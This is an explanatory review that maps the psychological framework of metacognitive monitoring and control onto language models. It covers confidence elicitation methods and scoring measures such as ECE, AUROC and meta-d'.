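# Metacognitive monitoring and metacognitive control in language models

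## The two-level framework and the parts of a language model

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. Examples include feeling that a name is on the tip of your tongue, and doubting a sum you have just done and rechecking it. The psychologist John Flavell coined the word in the 1970s, by analogy with "metalanguage". In the encyclopedia entry *Metacognition*, Proust (2025) describes it as a broad set of skills that people use to plan mental effort, notice errors, revise strategies and accept or reject conclusions.

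Psychologists call noticing an error *monitoring* and doing something about it *control*. Monitoring can occur without control, as when a driver knows he is too tired to drive but drives anyway. The same distinction applies to language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some quantity inside a model may track whether its answer is wrong, but it takes separate evidence to show that the model then withholds the answer, checks it or tries another method.

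### Two levels and two flows

The standard framework comes from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided mental processes into two interrelated levels, though their framework allows more. The *object level* does the task, such as memorising a word or producing an answer. The *meta level* receives information about the object level and can change what that level does. The names go back to the mathematician David Hilbert's "metamathematics" and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's "metalanguage".

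Nelson and Narens's second principle is that the meta level contains a dynamic model of the object level, something like a mental simulation. A student's sense of how well she has learned a chapter is such a model, because it represents the state of her memory and changes as she studies. Nelson and Narens took the requirement from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who argued in 1970 that a system needs such a model to steer a changing process from its present state to a goal. They set no minimum for how rich the model must be, which matters for simple systems. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature and switches the heating, so information flows both ways, but its "model" of the room is a single number.

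The third principle defines monitoring and control by the direction in which information flows, which Nelson and Narens compared to a telephone handset. In monitoring, which is like listening, information flows from the object level to the meta level and updates the meta level's model. In control, which is like speaking, information flows from the meta level to the object level and either changes the state of the process there or replaces the process. This starts, continues or stops an action. Continuing counts as control because time has passed and the situation has changed, even if the action looks the same.

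Control alone yields no information about the object level, just as a person who only speaks into a telephone learns nothing about the other end. The system therefore needs a separate monitoring component. Nelson and Narens called monitoring and control logically independent, "even if not always psychologically" so. The relation between the levels is also asymmetric, because the object level has no model of the meta level.

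They drew three arrangements that fail to qualify:

- A mechanism without feedback has control and no monitoring. A lawn sprinkler on a timer, which runs in the rain, would be an everyday case.
- A spy has information about a system and no control over it. Nelson and Narens's own example is a time traveller who may watch history and not affect it.
- Two equals exchange information symmetrically, like two department chairmen discussing their departments. Neither is the meta level of the other.

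It is easy to find a signal in a language model that carries information about an answer and to assume, perhaps wrongly, that the rest of the model uses it.

Researchers measure monitoring mostly by asking people about their own memory. Nelson and Narens proposed to treat these reports as data for psychologists to explain, rather than trust them as early astronomers trusted the telescope. A specialist in optics takes a similar approach when studying a telescope to learn where its image is faithful and where it distorts. Even a distorted report is interesting, because the person may be using the same distorted information to decide what to do next.

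Proust still states the same three principles, and she places them in the same tradition as the feedback loops that George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described in 1960, which test the current state against the goal, act on any discrepancy, and repeat until none remains. Theorists dispute how much the meta level has to represent. On one view, which Proust associates with the philosopher Peter Carruthers, uncertainty is metacognitive only if the creature explicitly judges that it is uncertain, which requires a concept of mental states. On the other view, a feeling of uncertainty is enough, and monkeys and infants can have it. Defenders of the first view object that if unconscious prediction and correction suffice, then keeping one's balance is metacognition too. Defenders of the second reply that metacognition assesses the quality of information, as in remembering or categorising,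 and involves conscious feelings, which balance does not. This reply is much weaker without the appeal to conscious feelings, which we cannot simply assume a language model has.

The line between the levels is not sharp in people either. Koriat and Helstrup, in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, note that the same kind of process can serve the task at one moment and supervise it at another, and that it is often hard to say which level a process belongs to. They keep the distinction because it is useful.

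### A student before an exam

Nelson and Narens used the example of a college student preparing for an exam. She first sets a standard for how well she must learn each item, adding a margin for what she expects to forget before the exam. She then makes four kinds of judgment at different points.

Before a student starts studying, she makes *ease-of-learning* judgments, such as that the formulas will be hard and the dates easy. These are largely inferences, because she has not learned the items yet. As she studies, she makes *judgments of learning*, which are predictions about whether she will later recall an item that she can recall now. In the exam, when she cannot retrieve an answer, she may have a *feeling of knowing*, a judgment that it is nevertheless in her memory. Once an answer comes to mind, she has some degree of *confidence* in it. The first three judgments are predictions, while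 confidence is an assessment of an answer she has already retrieved.

Each kind of judgment guides different control decisions. Ease-of-learning judgments influence how she chooses to study and plans her available time. Judgments of learning affect how long she studies an item, and she stops when the judgment reaches her standard. An initial feeling of knowing determines whether she searches her memory at all, and people can make that judgment faster than they can recall the answer. If she doesn't find the answer at first, the strength of the feeling affects how long she keeps searching. Her confidence in an answer determines whether she writes it down.

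Nelson and Narens report that ease-of-learning judgments, judgments of learning and feelings of knowing correlate only weakly with one another and differ in accuracy, so the four judgments apparently are not all based on a single quantity, the strength of the memory. Researchers in this field usually measure accuracy with the gamma correlation, $G = (C - D)/(C + D)$. Among all pairs of items in which one turned out right and the other wrong, excluding tied ratings, $C$ counts the pairs in which the person rated the right item higher, and $D$ counts the pairs in which she rated it lower. A gamma of 1 means perfect ordering and 0 means chance. For predicting later recall, judgments of learning had a gamma of 0.31 and ease-of-learning judgments 0.12.

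One theory holds that people judge whether they know something by inspecting the memory trace directly. Koriat and Helstrup argue instead that people infer it from cues, such as how familiar the question sounds or how easily fragments of an answer come to mind. In an experiment by Koriat, participants studied nonsense strings of letters, tried to recall them, and rated how likely they were to recognise the right string. Their ratings rose with the number of letters they produced, whether or not the letters were correct. The inference usually works because what comes to mind is more often right than wrong, but the resulting judgment can be too high or too low. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which flashing the correct answer very briefly on a screen raised recall from 10% to 28% but did not change the feeling of knowing.

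Nelson, Narens and colleagues tested whether people have *privileged access* to their own memories, meaning access that an observer of their behaviour lacks. A participant called the Target tried general-knowledge questions until she had missed fifteen, then ranked those fifteen by how likely she was to recognise the answer. An Observer who had watched her face, pauses and wrong guesses also ranked the questions by how likely she was to recognise the answer, as did a Judge who had seen none of this. The Target predicted her own performance significantly better than the Judge did. The Observer's accuracy fell in between and did not differ significantly from either's. A second experiment with a wider range of questions gave the same pattern. Nelson and Narens concluded that people do have idiosyncratic information about their memories, but the data support this less strongly, because the decisive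 comparison is between the Target and the Observer, and that difference was not significant in either experiment.

Other information can predict a person's performance better than their own judgment does, whether or not that judgment is privileged. In another study, people's feelings of knowing predicted their performance with a gamma of 0.28, while the rate at which other people recalled each answer predicted it with a gamma of 0.38. A self-assessment therefore counts as evidence of self-knowledge only if it predicts performance better than question difficulty does.

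Monitoring influences control, but only loosely. People generally spend longer on what they judge to be hard. According to Koriat and Helstrup, a review of published experiments found this preference in 35 of 46 conditions. Yet Nelson and Narens describe the correlations between judgment and study time as "far from unity", and some of the exceptions look sensible. Participants who had to recall only 10 pairs out of 30 chose to study the easier ones, and so do people under heavy time pressure. The decision depends on the goal as well as the judgment, so a change in behaviour need not mean that monitoring has changed.

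Control can also go wrong by relying on inaccurate monitoring. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, people were told to study each item until they were sure of getting 100% on the coming recall test, but they recalled only 49%. From the score alone, we can't tell whether monitoring failed because they misjudged their learning or control failed because they lost patience. There is good reason to suspect misjudgment. Just after studying a word pair, a student still has it in short-term memory, so it feels known, and she mistakes this for lasting knowledge. People who make the judgment a few items later, from the first word of the pair alone, predict their recall much more accurately.

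Self-direction can still help. Tullis and Benjamin (2011), in *On the effectiveness of self-paced learning*, let some learners set their own pace through a list of words and gave others no control over the pace. The self-paced learners did better on a later recognition test even when both groups had the same total study time, so their advantage must come from how they divided that time.

### Deciding whether to report an answer

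The part of this research most useful for language models concerns the last of the four judgments, confidence in an answer, and the choice to give or withhold the answer. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) presents a model of that choice in which an experimenter can measure monitoring and control separately.

Koriat and Goldsmith began with the example of a witness in court. Five people were present at an event, and she correctly names three of them. They would score her *quantity* at 60%, because she named three of the five, and her *accuracy* at 100%, because everyone she named was there. If she also names someone who was not there, quantity stays at 60% and accuracy falls to 75%. The two measures are equal when a test forces people to answer every question. They can differ only under *free report*, where a person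 may say "I don't remember".

The model runs as follows. A question prompts a search of memory, which produces a best candidate answer. Monitoring attaches to that candidate an assessed probability of being correct. Control compares the probability with a *report criterion*: the person gives the answer if the probability reaches the criterion and withholds it otherwise. (For language models the corresponding term is the abstention threshold.)

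The criterion should depend on the stakes. Suppose a correct answer earns $g$, a wrong one costs $c$, and silence earns nothing. Answering is worth it when $p \cdot g > (1-p) \cdot c$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{c}{g + c}.$$

The best criterion is 0.50 when the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer, and 10/11, or about 0.91, when the penalty is ten times the reward.

Performance under free report then depends on three things besides how much the person remembers: how well the assessed probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, how closely reporting follows those probabilities, and where the person sets the criterion. Koriat and Goldsmith call the first resolution; researchers who study language models usually call it *discrimination*. It differs from *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Someone who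 gets half her answers right and says "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her choose which answers to withhold.

In Koriat and Goldsmith's first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took a 60-item general-knowledge test twice. Some produced their own answers and others chose among five options. The first time, they had to answer every question and rate their confidence. The second time, they could skip questions. Half gained or lost equal amounts of money for correct and wrong answers, while the other half gained one shekel for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one. Confidence predicted whether an answer was correct with a gamma correlation of 0.87 for students who produced answers and 0.68 for those who chose them. It predicted whether they gave the answer even better, at 0.97 and 0.93. So people relied on their confidence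 more than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had no better guide. A threshold rule based on confidence reproduced 92% of their decisions, with an estimated threshold of 0.61 under mild penalties and 0.84 under harsh ones. The harsher penalty raised accuracy, but it lowered the number of correct answers given, once Koriat and Goldsmith had adjusted for a difference in how much the groups knew.

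The second experiment impaired monitoring but not control. Thirty students answered ordinary questions and deceptive ones, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which many people confidently answer with "Sydney."

| | Ordinary questions | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma, confidence and correctness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Gamma, confidence and giving the answer | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Estimated report criterion | 0.68 | 0.63 |
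| Accuracy when forced to answer | 27.9% | 11.8% |
| Accuracy when free to withhold | 75.0% | 21.0% |

The students applied nearly the same policy for withholding answers to both kinds of question. It nearly tripled their accuracy on ordinary questions but left them at 21% on deceptive ones, when they needed 50% to break even. Because the deceptive questions were also harder, Koriat and Goldsmith mixed ordinary questions with very difficult ones until the two sets had the same accuracy, 11.2%, when students had to answer every question. When the students could withhold answers, they reached 63% on the mixed set. On the deceptive questions, they lacked a usable signal of which answers were correct.

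The criterion can also change even when memory does not. According to Nelson and Narens, marijuana makes people volunteer more wrong answers without changing how often they recall the right one.

In such experiments, confidence and reporting are very closely correlated, but a questionnaire rating measures the internal signal only indirectly, and a third factor could in principle drive both. Psychologists cannot directly increase the signal in people to see whether reporting changes, but researchers can at least try this in a language model.

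### The parts of a language model

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of *layers*, typically dozens of them. Most layers work in two steps. First, *attention* brings information from earlier positions in the text into the current one, drawing more from some positions than from others. Then a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are its *activations*. They vary with the input, while the model's weights, which are set during training, stay fixed as it answers.

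A *forward pass* is one run from the input tokens to the top of the stack. In a standard pass, information travels only upward, so a higher layer cannot send a correction back to a lower one. The pass ends with a probability for each possible next token. The program then picks a token, adds it to the input and runs the next pass. This cycle is the *token loop*, and a 500-token answer takes 500 passes. Later passes can use the tokens already written and, through attention, activations from earlier positions.

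A *probe*, a tool that recurs in the experiments, is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. A researcher might record one layer's activations on thousands of questions, label each case by whether the model answered correctly, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the layer carries information about correctness, though the model may not use it.

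*Activation steering* tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations partway through a forward pass and observes how the output changes. The vector might be the average difference between activations on questions the model answers and questions it declines. If adding it makes the model decline more often, those activations affect the decision. This doesn't show that they carry a judgment about the answer, because a vector can promote refusal directly, and a large enough vector will disrupt almost any behavior. Researchers therefore compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same size and check whether the model still answers unrelated questions normally.

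## Mapping the two levels onto a language model

Nelson and Narens define the two levels by the flow of information between them, so the meta level does not have to be a separate organ or program. In language models, researchers have put the boundary between the levels in four different places.

| Where the line runs | What would carry monitoring | What would carry control |
|---|---|---|
| Between earlier and later layers of one forward pass | Activations that later layers receive from earlier ones | The later layers' influence on the probabilities for the next token |
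| Between earlier and later tokens of one response | Attention to the text so far | A written judgment, such as "I can't answer this", that changes the tokens after it |
| Between separate calls to the same model | The answer, copied into a new prompt that asks for an assessment | An instruction to stop, retry or revise, copied into the next prompt |
| Between the model and another model or program | The answer, and sometimes the model's probabilities or activations | The outside component's power to reject the answer or restart the run |

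### Four places for a meta level

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, looked for a meta level among a model's layers. They asked models whether they could answer factual questions and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Then they corrupted the part of the input that named the question's subject and restored the activations one layer at a time to see which layer recovered the original judgment. In the Qwen2.5 family, recovery was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Earlier research using the same method had traced factual recall to about one-third of the way through.

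That order would fit a meta level that reads the result of recall. But a model should resolve any question that depends on a recalled fact only after recalling that fact, so a late peak is weak evidence of a separate monitor, and Fu and colleagues don't claim to have proved that one exists. Control would be limited to the output, because a later layer can't restart recall in an earlier one.

A judgment in the token loop can influence everything that follows it. Fu and colleagues trained a model to write brief reasoning, then "yes" or "no", and then either an answer or an explanation of why it couldn't answer. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, they cut off a model's solution at successive points and asked the model whether it could solve the problem. The judgments moved toward a firm yes or no as more of the solution became available. However, they may not have become more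 accurate, because Fu and colleagues checked how well the early judgments predicted the final judgment rather than whether the solution was correct.

With separate calls, a designer can assign monitoring and control to different steps. *Knowing When to Critique* (2025) presents MetaCrit, a system with four agents. One answers, one evaluates the answer without changing it, one criticises and corrects it, and one combines the results. A single model could fill all four roles under different instructions. MetaCrit separates evaluation from correction because a system that does both in one step tends to "correct" answers that were already right. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) also uses separate calls. There, solution attempts are the object level, and self-assessments and a learned control rule are the meta level.

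The meta level can also be a separate program. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) consider agents, which are models that plan, use tools and read the results in a loop. They propose a monitor that follows the whole run and a controller that intervenes when the run goes wrong. They argue that existing retry loops usually repair only the latest answer. An agent that relies on such a loop might keep fixing failed commands without ever dropping a hopeless plan.

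Other researchers place the boundary between the levels even further out. *AI Training Manager* (2026) treats the training process as the object level, and *Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026) puts a student in the meta level, supervising what a chatbot writes. Monitoring and control are easy to identify in these cases, but the model is no longer assessing its own thinking. Similarly, a teacher who marks an essay monitors and controls a student's work, but this is not the student's metacognition.

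### Five tests

The framework implies five tests for any proposed meta level.

1. Information flows up. Something in the meta level must vary with the state of the process below, for example with whether the answer is right. Probes and confidence ratings test this.
2. Effects flow down. Changing the meta level's signal must change what the object level does. Researchers can test this by steering activations or by editing a written judgment.
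3. The meta level models the object level. Its assessment must represent this particular process and change when the process changes. A fixed rule that long questions are hard would fail.
4. The object level does not model the meta level. Two copies of a model that debate as equals fail, like Nelson and Narens's two department chairmen.
5. Each flow can be disturbed without the other. An experimenter should be able to corrupt the signal while the rule for acting on it stays the same, and to change the rule while the signal stays the same.

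When an engineer has connected a critic to a model, the first two tests are easy to pass because the connections are there by design, but the critic's signal may still be poor. Inside a forward pass, nobody has built in a monitor, so researchers have to find both flows. In the token loop, every token affects later ones, so an effect by itself is weak evidence. A convincing experiment would change "no" to "yes" in the generated text and show that this alters the decision to answer more than an irrelevant edit does.

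Fu and colleagues ran training experiments that bear on the third test. They taught seven models new facts and used AUROC to measure how well the models judged what they knew. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model answers correctly gets a higher rating than one it answers wrongly, so guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy rose in all seven models, but AUROC fell in six. In the worst case, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to guessing. Further training on the judgments raised AUROC to 0.79 and kept most of the gain in accuracy. So whatever these models use to represent their own knowledge doesn't update automatically when that knowledge changes.

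Fu and colleagues changed knowledge and monitoring but left control aside, so this is not yet the separation that the fifth test requires. A change in behaviour alone isn't enough either. Nelson and Narens report that people tested on Mount Everest gave fewer wrong answers at high altitude but recalled just as many right ones. They interpret this as a shift in the threshold for answering, but people may also have become better at spotting their errors. An experimenter therefore needs separate measures of confidence and of the decision to answer. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models, and distinguishes models that monitor without controlling, models that apply a blanket policy without monitoring, and models that monitor and control together.

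The fourth test is the hardest to apply strictly. The solver and reviewer may share the same weights, and a prompt may tell the solver that a reviewer will check its work, which gives the solver some information about the meta level. A looser version would require only that the solver not supervise the reviewer.

### Metareasoning: when to stop computing

AI researchers had their own two-level theory long before language models. A game-playing program must choose a move, but also which lines of play to explore and when to stop. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of the search as a decision, like the choice of a move. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968, when Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they were expected to improve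 the final decision.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the *value of computation* as this expected improvement minus the cost of computing. For a single step of computation, after which the program must act,

$$\text{value} = E[\text{best option after computing}] - \text{best option now} - \text{cost}.$$

The program computes further only while some computation has a positive value.

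A model from Hay and colleagues gives a small example. A program can take a safe option worth 0.5 or an untried option that pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the untried option is also worth 0.5 on average. Before choosing, the program can simulate the untried option once. Half the time the simulation succeeds, the estimated success rate rises to 2/3, and the program takes the untried option. The other half of the time it fails, the estimate falls to 1/3, and the program takes the safe option. The choice is then worth

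$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{7}{12} \approx 0.583.$$

The simulation adds 1/12, or about 0.083. It is worth running at a cost of 0.05 but not at 0.10.

Looking only one step ahead can make the program stop too early. If the first simulation succeeds, one more can't improve the choice, because even a failure would only lower the estimate from 2/3 to 1/2, a tie with the safe option. But two failures would lower it to 2/5, making the safe option better by 0.1. This has a 1/6 chance of happening, so the option of running two more simulations is worth 1/60, or about 0.017, before subtracting any penalty for computing time. If that penalty is small enough, the program should continue. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy always computes when the one-step rule would, but the reverse doesn't hold.

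Russell and Wefald used the one-step rule even though they showed that it fails in general. Their Othello program soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions in the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions. Doing better than such an approximation is difficult because choosing the best sequence of computations is itself intractable. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that with a good reasoner, perfect metareasoning may reach the same solution as no metareasoning while using more computation.

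Metareasoning fits the two-level framework well. Simulation results flow up, decisions to continue or stop flow down, and an explicit probability model represents what the program has learned so far, with no need for a feeling of uncertainty. But metareasoning requires a list of options, probabilities and costs, which a language model facing an open-ended question doesn't have. Thinking and acting can also be hard to separate. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the cost-benefit rule to agents that operate graphical interfaces, and notes that such an agent may have to act on its environment to get an observation.

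The rule can be built into a language model's training. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a method called RaM, which rewards a chain of reasoning for raising the log probability of the correct answer and subtracts a penalty for each token. Models trained this way write less on easy problems and more on hard ones. This is a useful form of control, but the trade-off between accuracy and length is calculated during training. The finished model may have learned to recognize hard questions without tracking its own progress on the one it is answering.

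### Monitor-Generate-Verify

Oh and Gobet base their proposal on psychology rather than on optimal decisions. Many systems that check their own work do so after writing an answer. Oh and Gobet cite evidence that models that start with a poor approach seldom recover, which lowers accuracy by nearly 20%. They therefore add a monitoring stage before the system writes anything, and express theories by Flavell and by Nelson and Narens as three algorithms. Each algorithm repeats a cycle of monitoring, generating and verifying.

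The algorithm based on Flavell covers problem solving in general. In the monitoring stage, the system retrieves what it knows about the task, the available strategies and its own past performance, and judges how difficult the task is. It then picks a strategy to match and carries it out. In the verification stage, it assesses the result, checking for plausibility if it is unsure the result is valid and for coherence if something seems to be missing. The system updates its knowledge and repeats the cycle until it reaches the goal. Oh and Gobet note that Flavell did not explain how people store the results of earlier cycles, so the algorithm has no good rule for giving up after repeated failures.

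The second algorithm describes studying. The system sets a standard by raising its target performance by a margin for forgetting, so a target of 0.80 and a margin of 10% give 0.88. It rates each item, using ease of learning in the first round and feeling of knowing in later rounds, and divides its effort in inverse proportion to the ratings. If it has ten minutes for two items rated 0.2 and 0.8, the first gets eight minutes and the second gets two. After studying, it makes a judgment of learning for each item and drops the items whose judgments reach the standard. If these judgments are probabilities, a target of 100% with any positive margin sets a standard that no item can reach, so the loop never ends.

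Dividing effort this way fits the finding that people spend longer on items they expect to be hard, but it does not fit the evidence on feeling of knowing. Nelson and Narens report that when people had failed to recall answers to general-knowledge questions, they later tended to spend more time studying the answers they felt more strongly that they knew. The algorithm would spend less time on those answers.

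The third algorithm describes the search for an answer:

1. Two counters collect evidence that the answer is in memory and evidence that it isn't.
2. If the evidence is weak overall, the system searches intensively. If it is strong and mostly positive, the system searches normally, and if it is strong and mostly negative, the system stops.
3. The search runs automatically and returns a candidate answer or nothing.
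4. If confidence in the candidate reaches a threshold, the system gives the answer. If the search found nothing and the negative evidence is stronger, it gives no answer.
5. Otherwise the system lowers its thresholds for evidence and for confidence, and starts again.

The thresholds fall exponentially with the number of cycles and failed attempts. If the confidence threshold starts at 0.80 and the decay constant is 0.1, the threshold is about 0.72 in the second cycle and 0.59 in the third. The system would reject an answer with confidence 0.6 in the first cycle but accept it in the third.

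Nelson and Narens suggest that people may lower their threshold when a further search turns up nothing better, but the exponential form is Oh and Gobet's reading. Lowering the threshold this way is hard to justify as a policy, because Koriat and Goldsmith's criterion depends on the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one, and neither changes with the length of the search. Failed searches may be a good reason to stop looking, but they don't make a doubtful answer safer to give. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that they offer no such justification for their design, and no experiments. They also leave open how a neural network would compute the ratings, though they suggest starting from the model's token probabilities. Their algorithms are most useful as a list of parts that a system might lack.

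### Borrowed words

Much research on language models uses the psychologists' terms more loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and find no agreed definition of metacognition. Authors often use the word for any system that reflects on its output and revises it.

In people, a "feeling of knowing" concerns an answer they can't currently recall. Research on language models has used the term in two other senses. Fu and colleagues use it for a model's judgment that it can answer a question, including questions it could answer at once. *Knowing When to Critique* uses it for an assessment of an answer the system has already produced, which psychologists would call confidence.

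The meaning of "object level" also varies. Hay and colleagues use "object-level" for the choice of an action in the world. The manifesto *Metareasoning* puts actions at a separate "ground level" and reserves the object level for reasoning, which is closer to Nelson and Narens's usage.

Some changes of wording blur the distinction between monitoring and control. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* credits Nelson and Narens with distinguishing retrospective monitoring from "prospective regulation", meaning a change of strategy before responding. Nelson and Narens instead distinguished two kinds of monitoring, judgments about a past response and judgments about a future one. Changing strategy is control, so testing it doesn't show whether a model predicts its own performance.

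Some model studies use "judgment of learning", psychologists' term for a prediction of later recall, to mean confidence in an answer already given. The two judgments require different evidence, because only a prediction of recall has to account for forgetting. In the usual experiment, a model's weights stay fixed between question and rating, so it has no study period and nothing to forget. A closer equivalent would be to train a model on new facts, ask which ones it will still recall after further training on other material, and then test it. Until researchers run such experiments, findings about human judgments of learning, such as their greater accuracy when people wait a few items before making them, give little reason to expect the same of a model rating its own answers.

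## Confidence as a monitoring signal and how it is scored

Most evidence that language models monitor their answers comes from comparing a confidence score with whether the answer was right. Researchers obtain that score in several ways, and the method affects how well a model appears to detect its own errors.

### Five ways to obtain a confidence score

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
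|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | The question | The probability of the tokens in the model's answer |
| Probability of "true" | The question, an answer, and a prompt asking if the answer is true | The probability of "true" relative to "false" |
| Verbal rating | The question and a request to rate confidence | A number or phrase, such as "95" or "almost certain" |
| Agreement across samples | The same question, many times | The share of answers that agree |
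| Rating before solving | The question and a request to predict success | A prediction made before there is an answer |

Answer-token probability is the most direct measure of confidence. On a multiple-choice question, researchers read off the probability of the chosen letter. Longer answers require combining the probabilities of several tokens, and Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, averages their logarithms. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36, but the average corresponds to 0.71 per token. Without averaging, long answers would look doubtful just because they are long. The main distortion comes from wording. A model may have the fact right but split its probability between two phrasings, and a fluent falsehood can score well. Cacioli therefore calls the score a measure of fluency rather than a pure metacognitive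 signal. Some companies also don't let outsiders see their models' token probabilities.

Asking a model whether its answer is true reduces the problem of wording. This method goes back to Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). As Steyvers and Peters describe it in their review, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), the model writes an answer, then a separate prompt asks whether that answer is true. If "true" gets a probability of 0.6 and "false" gets 0.2, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Kadavath and colleagues found that models could distinguish questions they answered correctly from those they didn't, and that larger models did this better. But the second prompt presents the answer as text, so the model may judge it as it would judge someone else's answer. And if a false belief produced the answer,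 the model will probably endorse it because of the same belief.

Verbal ratings work with any chatbot because they need only text, but training distorts them. Steyvers and Peters note that people tend to prefer answers that don't express uncertainty and that companies tune models to such preferences, which may be why models seldom express it. They also report that token probabilities consistently separate right answers from wrong ones better than verbal ratings do, so a model's stated confidence can leave out information that its output probabilities contain.

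To measure agreement, a researcher might ask the same question ten times and score an answer 0.7 if seven of the runs produce it. Some versions treat differently worded answers as agreeing if they mean the same thing. Steyvers and Peters compare this with Koriat's theory that people's confidence comes from how consistently the same answer comes to mind. The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because the wrong answer then gets a perfect score. Agreement also depends on *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a temperature of zero, every run should give the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

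A rating given before solving can draw only on the question and what the model computes while reading it, so it may reflect little more than how hard the question looks. A survey by Liu and colleagues describes work by Barkan and colleagues in which leading models predicted their own success better than chance, but their predictions did not improve as they became more familiar with the task. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, predicted no better than other models. Other studies in the survey found that models have particular trouble predicting difficulty on hard or unfamiliar problems, where a warning would be most useful.

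### Calibration error and AUROC

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

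where $N$ is the total number of answers and $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$.

AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher rating than a random wrong one, with a tie counted as half. It depends only on the order of the ratings. If there are no ties, it equals $(1+G)/2$, where $G$ is the gamma correlation, so a gamma of 0.87 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.94. Gamma ignores ties, and language models often give many answers the same rating. A model that rates nearly every answer 95 can therefore get a high gamma from a few exceptions.

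Suppose models A and B each answer 70% of questions correctly. Model A always gives a confidence of 0.9. Model B gives 0.6 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong.

All of A's answers fall into one bin, so its ECE is $|0.7 - 0.9| = 0.20$. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. B's right answers have an accuracy of 1 and a confidence of 0.6, while its wrong answers have an accuracy of 0 and a confidence of 0.5. With ten equal bins, these fall into separate bins, and

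$$\text{ECE}_B = 0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.43.$$

But every right answer has a higher rating than every wrong one, so B's AUROC is 1.0.

Model A has the lower calibration error, but only Model B's confidence can be used to choose which answers to withhold. Withholding B's answers below a confidence of 0.55 removes all the wrong ones and keeps all the right ones. Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so any threshold keeps all of its answers or none.

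B's calibration is also easy to repair. Anyone with a set of marked answers can replace 0.6 with 1 and 0.5 with 0, which reduces B's ECE to zero. Replacing A's 0.9 with 0.7 reduces A's ECE to zero too, but its AUROC stays at 0.5 because right and wrong answers still get the same confidence.

Calibration still matters if someone sets the threshold based on the stakes, without any marked answers. When the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the reward for a right one, the threshold under Koriat and Goldsmith's rule is about 0.91. B would then withhold all its answers, including the correct ones.

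ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With three equal bins, 0.5 and 0.6 both fall into the middle one, where the average confidence is 0.57. B's ECE is then 0.13, lower than A's, though B's answers and ratings haven't changed.

### Meta-d′: confidence relative to task performance

AUROC can mislead when researchers compare tasks of different difficulty. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) point out that a model's performance on a task limits how much information is available for its confidence ratings. They recommend *meta-d′*, a standard measure in psychology that accounts for this limit.

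Meta-d′ comes from signal detection theory, which applies to choices between two alternatives, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of evidence on a single scale. The evidence from positive sentences follows one bell curve and the evidence from negative sentences follows another with a lower mean, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model answers "positive" when the evidence exceeds a criterion, $c$. The distance between the two means, called $d'$, measures how well the model can tell the sentences apart:

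$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

$H$ is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, $F$ is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If $H$ is 84% and $F$ is 16%, $z(H)$ is about 1 and $z(F)$ is about −1, so $d'$ is about 2.

An ideal observer would base its confidence on how far the evidence lies from the criterion, but even its AUROC depends on task difficulty. With the criterion midway between the curves and a fine enough rating scale, its AUROC is about 0.66 when $d'$ is 1 and about 0.90 when $d'$ is 3. When $d'$ is 1, the task is harder and a larger share of the errors come from evidence that clearly favors the wrong answer. The observer cannot identify these errors from the evidence.

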